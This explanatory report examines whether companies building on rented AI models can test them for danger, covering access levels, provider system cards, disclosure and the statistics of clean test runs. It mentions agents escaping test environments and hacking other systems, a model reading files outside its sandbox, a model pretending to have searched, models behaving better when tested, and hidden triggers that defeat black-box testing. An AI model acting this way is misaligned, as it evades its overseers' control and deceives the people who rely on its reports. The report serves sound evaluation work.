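# Whether companies that build on AI models they cannot inspect can test them for danger

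## What a company building on an AI model can see and what it needs to know

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, which companies can build many different products on. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are foundation models. Few companies could afford to train one, so most rent one instead. Their software sends text to and receives text from a model on another company's servers through a paid application programming interface (API). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year.

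A model that explains laboratory methods well may also help somebody make a biological weapon, and one that writes good code may help somebody break into a network. The company that trained the model can examine it directly, retrain it and read its own test records. A company that rents the model can usually do very little of this, but it still has to decide whether the model is safe to offer to its own users.

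### Providers, deployers and an invented firm

In this report, a provider is a company that trains a foundation model and sells access to it. A deployer builds a product on a provider's model and offers that product to users.

A hypothetical company with twelve employees sells an AI assistant to laboratories. Users ask why a cell culture died or how to adapt a protocol, and the assistant answers, drawing on the laboratory's own documents. It handles 200,000 conversations a month. The company has $10,000 for testing, or five cents per conversation for one month, and nobody there has ever evaluated a model for dangerous abilities. Its model provider has released a more capable model. The company must decide whether to move the assistant to the new model and, if so, whether to let it plan experiments and order supplies as well as answer questions.

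The EU's AI Act uses the word "deployer" differently. It defines a deployer, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". By that definition, the laboratories that buy the assistant are the deployers, and the twelve-person firm is a "downstream provider", a company that integrates an AI model into its own system. This doesn't make the firm the provider of the model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a company becomes the model's provider only if it modifies the model substantially, and the invented firm only writes instructions for the model and connects it to documents.

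### What different kinds of access allow

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on how much access its owner gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The tester can still run a prepared set of questions, write manipulative prompts by hand, reuse prompts that worked against another model, or use a program to vary prompts by trial and error.

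Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This helps testers search for prompts that produce harmful answers, because they can see when a change to a prompt makes such an answer more likely, even if the model still refuses.

A tester with white-box access can see the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The tester can then calculate which change to an input would make a harmful answer more likely. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning does not reveal.

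Casper and colleagues introduce the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about the model: its training data, code, documentation, deployment details, and the provider's internal test findings. It is independent of the other kinds of access. For example, someone with the provider's complete test records and no login could check how the provider ran its tests but could not query the model.

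Commercial interfaces do not fit neatly into one of these categories. Some providers sell fine-tuning, and Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its interface until it acted on harmful instructions. But word probabilities are often unavailable. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error that some GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A customer may therefore have some grey-box access, on terms the provider sets, but for most purposes works with a black box.

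### Three levels for outside evaluators

Providers of the most advanced models give selected outside evaluators more access than customers get, letting them examine a model before release. Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), promise these evaluators adequate access, information and time. The meaning of "adequate" is rather open, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to define it. Each level separately sets how much access the evaluator has to the model, what the provider discloses, and how long the evaluator has.

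Charnock and colleagues call the lowest level, Access Level 1, "black-box", though it gives much more access than the term suggests. The evaluator gets a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can also switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, read the model's full written reasoning, and query snapshots of the model from different points in its training. The provider discloses which topics it excluded from the training data, how well its safeguards perform, and at least something about its internal results. The evaluator has this access for at least 20 business days. Access Level 2 adds grey-box methods such as fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Access Level 3 adds white-box access and full internal test reports, which, according to them, no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed model.

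Charnock and colleagues base these proposals on their own reading of the European code, and evaluators often work with less than they propose. Level 1 is still a useful yardstick because they consider it the minimum for a frontier model.

### Where an ordinary customer stands

A customer such as the laboratory firm falls below that minimum. It has no access to the model before release and only the commercial version afterwards, a position that Charnock and colleagues describe but do not count as a level of access. They say testers in this position cannot evaluate a model reliably, because safeguards on the released version can hide the full extent of the model's abilities, and rate limits may keep testers from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

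| | Ordinary customer | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Commercial version, safeguards on | Also a version without refusal training; filters the evaluator can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training and the filters themselves |
| Written reasoning | Often only a summary | Full | Full | Full |
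| Information | What the provider publishes or the law obliges it to hand over | Adds system prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and settings | Adds full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | From release until the provider retires the model | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The customer has more time, since nobody ends its evaluation after four weeks. Everything else in its column makes results harder to interpret. If the customer asks for help with a dangerous pathogen and gets a refusal, the model may not know the answer, it may know but have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. Casper and colleagues note that a tester with black-box access cannot study the filters apart from the rest of the system. An evaluator at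 Level 1 can remove much of the ambiguity by turning the filters off and putting the same question to the version without refusal training.

The model's written reasoning would help too, since it might show whether the model was refusing the task or was stuck. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a customer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, says that the company bills customers for the raw reasoning but does not show it to them, and offers a summary instead.

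Testing may even change the system being tested. OpenAI warns in its help pages that a high volume of biology or cybersecurity requests that its systems judge risky can trigger temporary extra checks on an account. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, these checks may then run on every request, whatever its subject. According to its *Safety checks* page, OpenAI may also block individual users over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. To the provider, a small firm that sends several hundred questions about pathogens in one afternoon looks much like a customer with bad intentions, and the firm has no technical contact there to explain itself to.

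The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that model providers must give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum list on the Commission's *Annex XII* page covers intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input formats, the licence, and the data used for training and testing, but not the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. For the most advanced models, those results belong in the technical documentation described in Annex XI of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *AI Act Documents*. Signatories of the Commission's code keep detailed evaluation results ready in case the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, asks for them. They also publish a summary where necessary, with sensitive parts removed. Providers may choose to tell their customers more than the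 Annex XII list requires.

### Four claims about danger

The question "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague for anyone to test because it combines separate questions about what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, and what stops it.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if used, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or hacking without human guidance. A tendency is a pattern in how the model behaves, intended or not. The European Commission's code calls these "propensities", lists them separately from capabilities, and includes deceptive use of abilities and unreliability among them. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that keep a capability from being used. One model can have all three. For example, it might be able to explain how to make a virus more transmissible, be trained to refuse, and occasionally report a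 failed control experiment as a success.

A deployer might therefore want to make any of four claims:

1. The model has a certain dangerous capability.
2. The model lacks that capability.
3. The model tends to misbehave in a certain way.
4. The product adds danger beyond that of the bare model.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes different work from showing that it lacks one. Both depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, whether by better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Let s(e) be the score a model reaches on some dangerous task under elicitation method e, and t the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. The capability is present if s(e) ≥ t for at least one method. It is absent, for practical purposes, if s(e) < t for every method that a realistic attacker could use. One success is enough to show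 presence, but a failure rules out only one method, and nobody can list them all. As testing continues, the best score so far can only stay the same or rise.

Confirming that a model has a dangerous capability is also difficult. A fluent, alarming answer about a pathogen may be wrong, or may repeat what any textbook contains, so someone with the right expertise has to judge it. Signatories of the European code undertake to staff their evaluations with people who have, for instance, a doctorate or three years of work in a relevant field. The laboratory firm may well employ biologists, but evaluating a model is a separate skill from knowing biology, and signatories undertake to have both in a team.

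A claim about a model's tendency is a claim about how often it does something across the situations it meets in actual use, and that rate changes with the situations. If the assistant misreported a control experiment in one conversation out of 10,000, the firm's users would run into this about 20 times a month. Catching the model doing it once would prove that it can happen, but not show how often it does.

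Measuring the danger a product adds requires comparing a model-level test, which examines the foundation model by itself, with a product-level test, which examines the finished application, including its instructions, data, tools and permissions. The results can differ greatly. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work on techniques such as tool use and prompting, and report that most of them improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A deployer can raise the risk this way without meaning to. The laboratory firm might tell the model that every user is a trained scientist, which could make it more likely to answer, or let it order reagents, which the bare model cannot do from a chat window. The product could also be safer than the bare model if its instructions confine it to routine work and it declines other requests.

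The laboratory firm can make its decision without settling all four claims. To let the assistant answer questions on the new model, the firm needs some reason to think that dangerous capabilities are absent or that the safeguards hold, and that misreported experiments are rare enough for its customers to accept. Before letting the assistant order supplies, the firm must also consider whether doing so adds danger. It cannot just wait for the provider's results on this, because the provider has never seen the firm's ordering tool or the documents in its customers' laboratories. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that providers can foresee the risks of every downstream modification.

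## Reading the provider's own safety test results

Most of what a deployer can learn about a model's dangerous capabilities comes from its system card, the provider's report on the model's tests and safety measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can buy Fable, while Anthropic gives only vetted customers direct access to Mythos. Version 5.2 of both followed in November.

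### One claim, from threat to decision

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to try to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2.

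The definition of CB-2 is based on a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. Anthropic assumes that the main barrier to developing new weapons is a shortage of expertise, so it tests whether the model can supply that expertise.

Anthropic ran two automated tests with Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that is not described. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people, drawn from the strongest US candidates for jobs that combine biology and machine learning. Anthropic calls a result notable if the model's average beats the 75th percentile of these people, and sets a higher threshold at the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction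 beat the best person.

In the other test, Mythos 5.1 was given 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and estimated whether each would assemble properly. Using only its own reasoning, it beat the test's benchmark, which was the score of ESM-2, an AI model specialised in proteins.

The model therefore exceeded a mark on both tests, but Anthropic still decided it was below the threshold. Anthropic uses these marks only to decide when to pay attention. It calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, and it based its decision much more on what people found when they worked with the model.

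Specialists in biological and chemical defence used the model to plan catastrophic attacks, then rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

A planning exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. CB-2 is about replacing specialists.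 Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap in this scenario, but it gives more weight to the weaknesses its testers reported. The model rarely had new ideas, made overoptimistic plans until someone objected, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as precise figures.

Anthropic holds its conclusion "with some uncertainty", and it may well be right. But a deployer can't check it against a rule, because Anthropic doesn't say what score would have put the model over CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same problem with the next card. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic again placed the new model below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks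 what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

### What to check behind a score

Readers first need to know which version of the model produced a result. In its summary of the risk findings, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. But two pages later, in its account of the methods, it writes that several scores from the attack-planning exercises and the automated tests for CB-1 came from an earlier helpful-only version, because those tests were prone to refusals.

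Testing the helpful-only version makes sense, but Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses its testers reported are more pronounced in that version than in the final one. Those weaknesses are Anthropic's main reason for placing the model below CB-2, so the final version may be somewhat more capable than the one the experts judged. Anthropic says it readily sees similar weaknesses in the final version, and that the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

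A score also depends on how much elicitation went into it. On the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Those limits make for a reasonable comparison between people and the model, but a well-funded weapons team would have no reason to stop there. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens cost at most $40 at normal speed. Anthropic also tried a more generous version of the task, with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its score on the basic test was not the best it could do. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the reports.

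Human baselines need the same scrutiny. On a multiple-choice test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and experts averaged 0.221. The model's score clearly reflects extensive virology knowledge, but such a test cannot show whether a novice could grow a virus with the model's help. The virus-shell test has no human baseline, only the comparison with ESM-2.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. Anthropic recently updated the virology test to suit newer models. Claude Mythos 5 scores higher than Claude Opus 5 on the updated test (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the old one (0.56 to 0.59). A deployer comparing scores from two cards should first check that the test hasn't changed.

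Some tests also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. The test's automatic grader can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and reject an approach that might be valid. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but that result could overstate or understate its ability.

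A provider's omissions can be difficult to spot. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. It has also redacted many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on redactions and another on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below CB-2" may mean something slightly different in cards from before and after August 2026.

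Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on June 9, and two days later Anthropic corrected several figures in which "Mythos" should have been "Fable". OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card after release. A deployer that bases a decision on a card should save a dated copy.

Anthropic offers some findings in the Mythos 5.1 card as reassurance, and these may be the most useful ones for the twelve-person laboratory firm. Testers found that the model gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and planned experiments that ignored limits on space and staff. These mistakes make the model less useful to a weapons developer, but also to a customer asking why a cell culture died. Users who knew how to challenge the model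 caught more of its errors, so the firm should worry most about its least experienced users.

### Results with and without safeguards

A test with safeguards off shows what the model can do, which matters if somebody steals the weights, finds a way round the filters or gets permission to use a less restricted version. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get out of the model today. The same model can give alarming results with safeguards off and reassuring ones with them on. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards.

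The two kinds of result can be roughly combined. Let c be the share of dangerous requests that the bare model answers usefully, and b the share of those answers that the safeguards stop. A single request then succeeds with probability c(1 − b), and at least one of n independent requests succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c(1 − b))ⁿ. For example, with invented figures of 0.8 for c and 0.99 for b, one request succeeds 0.8% of the time, but a hundred requests give a 55% chance of at least one success. A 99% block rate is therefore not enough to dismiss a dangerous capability, although real attempts are not independent, since a provider may block an account that keeps trying.

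Results with safeguards on also go out of date faster, because a provider can change a filter without retraining the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August, to stop the filter from rejecting harmless work, but still blocked risky fields such as virology and toxicology. A June test of that filter would describe a stricter product than the one on sale after the change. In September Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". This could mean the June filter or the August one, so a deployer would have to ask which.

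A test run without safeguards can make a product look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a test of AI agents. Anthropic ran that test without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The low refusal rate is a reason to ask about those safeguards, but it doesn't show how often a paying customer could get help with malicious requests.

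The laboratory firm's users often ask about biology, so a strict filter will wrongly block some of them. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the firm might be tempted to do so. If Anthropic accepted it, the firm could no longer rely on tests of Fable's safeguards and would have to control much more carefully who used its assistant.

### How much providers disclose

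Few releases come with anything as detailed as Anthropic's cards. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. It found them for 31 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results published at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the summary does not account for the remaining 13.

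The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so 3.6% is probably a poor guide to the chance of finding results for a company's best-known model. Still, the low figure is a good reason not to assume that results exist.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look far better. The paper covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter, and 376 (75.2% of the 500) had cards with fields specifically about safety.

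Most of the gap between 75.2% and 3.6% probably comes from what each study counted. SemiAnalysis looked for a test result for a particular model, whereas Chae and colleagues counted safety fields and searched for keywords. They found terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards, but a card can contain such a term without reporting a test. They note that the safety section is often a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no test method or description of how the model failed. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered.

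Not all Western companies do better than Chinese ones. A review panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded how nine companies assess risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Elon Musk's xAI received a D−, and the French company Mistral received an F, as did three Chinese companies. If a cheaper model comes without usable test results, a deployer can count that against it, because the deployer will have to find the missing evidence elsewhere or do without it.

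### What the law entitles a deployer to

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act gives the laboratory firm a right to documentation from the model's provider, but not to the results of dangerous-capability tests. Providers may also protect their trade secrets. Under Article 53(2), they do not have to supply the documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

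The firm can still ask the provider which version it tested, whether the biology filter has changed since, and whether the published results apply to the service the firm is buying. Providers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to give companies that build on their models the additional information they need to integrate the model, normally within 14 days of a request.

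California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. The firm can read these reports, but the act gives it no right to the records behind them.

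In the Californian law, "catastrophic" refers only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause such an incident, but one that misreports control experiments to a few hundred laboratories almost certainly wouldn't. The developer therefore has no duty under this law to tell the firm about the misreporting.

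Chae and colleagues point out that rules tied to training computation mainly reach the largest models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. A firm that chooses a smaller open-weight model to save money may therefore have no right to documentation under EU law and no California report to read.

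### A seller's evidence about its own product

Providers have a conflict of interest. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what to publish, and they earn less if the results show they should restrict or delay a model. Even an outside evaluator's results may reach the reader through the provider. METR (2026), which tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 without payment, let Anthropic review and edit its summary before agreeing on the final text.

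Yet nobody else could have done most of the work described above. Anthropic had a version of the model without refusal training, snapshots from different stages of training, and staff with months of experience with Claude models. It could also bring in defence specialists and partners with unpublished data. The laboratory firm has only $10,000 and none of these resources. It would discard its best evidence if it ignored the provider's results because the provider is biased.

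It is better to weigh each statement by whether the provider gains from it. Anthropic says it cannot be sure that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, but it treats the model as if it has, and so runs filters that turn away some legitimate customers. It also reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A company has little to gain by inventing such findings. The claim that the model falls short of CB-2 is more convenient for Anthropic. It is also harder to establish, even for an honest tester, because it requires showing that a capability is absent.

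Honest testers can be wrong about their own models too. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's case, in July, involved Hugging Face. These companies had the fullest access to the models and the most experience testing them, and the tests themselves caused harm. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", saying it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

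A provider's view of a capability can also change overnight. In a notice about its next generation of models, OpenAI wrote that new results had led it to "conclude last night that we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower.

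The laboratory firm can accept Anthropic's statement that the model may help someone make a known weapon, and plan its safeguards accordingly. It should treat the finding on new weapons as provisional and reread the card whenever Anthropic changes the model, the filters or the threshold. The card does not cover what happens when the assistant can order reagents.

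## How much a run of clean test results proves

Suppose the laboratory firm runs 3,000 test conversations through its assistant on the new model, and a grader finds nothing wrong with any of them. The assistant may still fail sometimes, and the firm can work out how often it could be failing without the tests having caught it. The answer depends on how many tests the firm ran and where they came from.

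### The arithmetic of zero failures

Let p be the probability that the assistant fails in one conversation. If n test conversations are independent, they all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, and the convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

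In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. For the laboratory firm, 3,000 clean tests put the upper limit at one failure in 1,000 conversations, which is up to 200 failures a month at 200,000 conversations a month.

The 95% means that an assistant failing more often than the limit would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. The chance that the true rate is below the limit also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

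The same reasoning gives the number of tests needed to catch a failure of known frequency. If a failure occurs with frequency ε, then m tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). So ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to see it at least once with probability at least 1 − η. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tests. It takes 1,000 tests on average to see the failure, but 2,996 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

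| Failure rate | Failures a month in 200,000 conversations | Chance that 3,000 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | Practically zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 97% | 300,000 |

The firm's 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, but its customers will run into that failure about twice a month. To catch it beforehand, the firm would need to run about 300,000 tests, as many conversations as its customers have in a month and a half. Its $10,000 would then cover only about three cents per test, including grading.

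### False alarms

A twelve-person company could not read 300,000 answers, so it would need an automated grader, probably another language model. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers, someone would have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find about three real failures. At two minutes per flag, that would take about 100 hours.

Medical screening has the same problem. *The First Positive* (2022) shows that, for a condition affecting one person in 250,000, every positive result is correct if the test never gives a false alarm, but only 4.9% are correct if it gives one false alarm per 13,000 tests. By the rule of 3/n, to show that the grader's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000 answers it already knew were good, and the grader would have to pass them all.

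Graders also miss some real failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the firm needs twice as many tests, because each test is half as likely to reveal a failure.

### Reworded prompts and repeated attempts

An easy way to get 3,000 tests is to write 30 questions and have a language model rephrase each one 100 times, but the rephrased versions are not independent tests. If the assistant correctly handles a question about contaminated cell cultures, it will probably also handle the same question in other words.

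In an extreme case, the assistant might always fail in one out of every 100 kinds of situation, however the user phrases the question, and never fail in the others. A sample of 3,000 independently chosen situations would almost certainly include a bad one. Testing 30 situations in 100 wordings each also takes 3,000 tests, but it would miss every bad situation 74% of the time. For a failure of this kind, those 3,000 tests are only as informative as 30, so the firm's upper limit on the failure rate is about one in ten instead of one in 1,000.

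Real failures usually lie between these extremes, because wording and chance both have some effect. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each question an "elicitation probability", the share of sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour. They found that many questions the model nearly always refuses will produce a harmful answer if someone asks often enough. Repeating a question is therefore a good way to measure its risk, but it reveals little about questions nobody has asked.

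A clean result is also weak evidence if the firm found a failure, changed its instructions to the model and ran the same 3,000 conversations again, because it has fitted the instructions to those conversations. Using new tests each time doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the firm tries ten versions of its instructions, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 conversations, and gives each version 3,000 new tests. There is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes without a failure, and the firm would choose that version.

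### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of conversation the tests were drawn from. Srivastava's theorems concern a model that behaves safely except when an input has a particular feature, a "trigger". The trigger appears with probability ε in the tester's inputs and with a higher probability δ in real use. It can arise without anyone planting it, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car tested with hardly any snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

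The theorems compare this unsafe model with a safe one under strict assumptions. The two models give identical answers unless the trigger is present, in which case their answers have nothing in common. The tester sees only outputs and never receives an input from real use. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A passive tester draws m test inputs at random and estimates the risk in real use. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the estimate will be off by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on average. The probability that no test contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case the tester sees identical results from both models. Their real risks differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both.

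For example, suppose the new model always invents readings when a customer uploads a scanned instrument printout, and never does so otherwise, so that L = 1. One in ten real conversations includes such a printout, but only one in 100,000 of the tests the firm's staff write would include one. With 3,000 tests, the guaranteed minimum error is 0.1/4 × 0.97, or about 2.4 percentage points. The firm's actual error would probably be much larger, because it would most likely see a clean run and estimate a rate near zero while the assistant was inventing readings 20,000 times a month.

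An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, expect this to make an audit better at finding violations. In practice it probably does, since failures tend to cluster and a strange answer helps the tester decide where to look next. Srivastava constructs a case where adaptive testing can't help. A random rule scatters the triggers over all possible inputs, so any input, however it is chosen, has the same probability ε of being a trigger. The chance of hitting a trigger in m tests is then at most mε, and the error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

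With the same ε, L and number of tests, this second limit is equivalent to only about half a conversation a month. The construction makes the trigger as rare in real use as in testing, on average, so there is less risk to misjudge. To make triggers common in use but still hidden from an adaptive tester, Srivastava uses cryptography. Whoever controls the deployment holds a secret key that produces triggers, and no tester can feasibly find one without it. This scenario describes deliberate sabotage, and the proof fails if the tester can compute the trigger rule for inputs it chooses.

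These are worst cases, and Srivastava states that they don't imply ordinary trained models behave this way. The passive theorem is still the more worrying one for a deployer, because a firm could come close to meeting its conditions just by writing its tests in the office.

### What real conversations add

The laboratory firm has a supply of real inputs, which Srivastava's black-box testers lack. If its contracts allow, it can draw old conversations at random and have the new model answer them, so it no longer has to guess which features matter. If one conversation in ten includes a scanned printout, a random sample of 30 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

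Srivastava also proves that a white-box tester can estimate the risk using a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity to detect whether the trigger is active. But this tester is also allowed to use inputs from real use, so it differs from the black-box testers in two ways. Srivastava's formula requires about 39,500 samples from real use, and as many test inputs, to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the probe is perfect. Someone who only grades the answers in randomly chosen real conversations needs about 740 of them, by the same inequality Srivastava uses. The larger figure is cautious, and the smaller one holds only if the grader is reliable. Even so, the real inputs seem to account for much of the white-box tester's advantage.

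OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The forecasts did better mainly where a rate had changed by half or more.

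The largest error was an underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. At the laboratory firm's volume, the forecast would mean three cases a month and the measured rate would mean 70. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. The firm should therefore replay conversations through the same software, documents and settings that its customers use.

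A company without users yet could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is surprisingly good, but both WildChat and the rates it was used to predict come from ChatGPT users, so it would probably be a poorer guide to an assistant for laboratories.

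Replaying old conversations does not reduce the number of tests needed to find a rare failure. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. The old conversations also come from a product that could not order reagents, so they can't show what the assistant would do if it could. They may not include anyone trying to make a weapon either. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it does with customers.

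### Forecasting failures too rare to see

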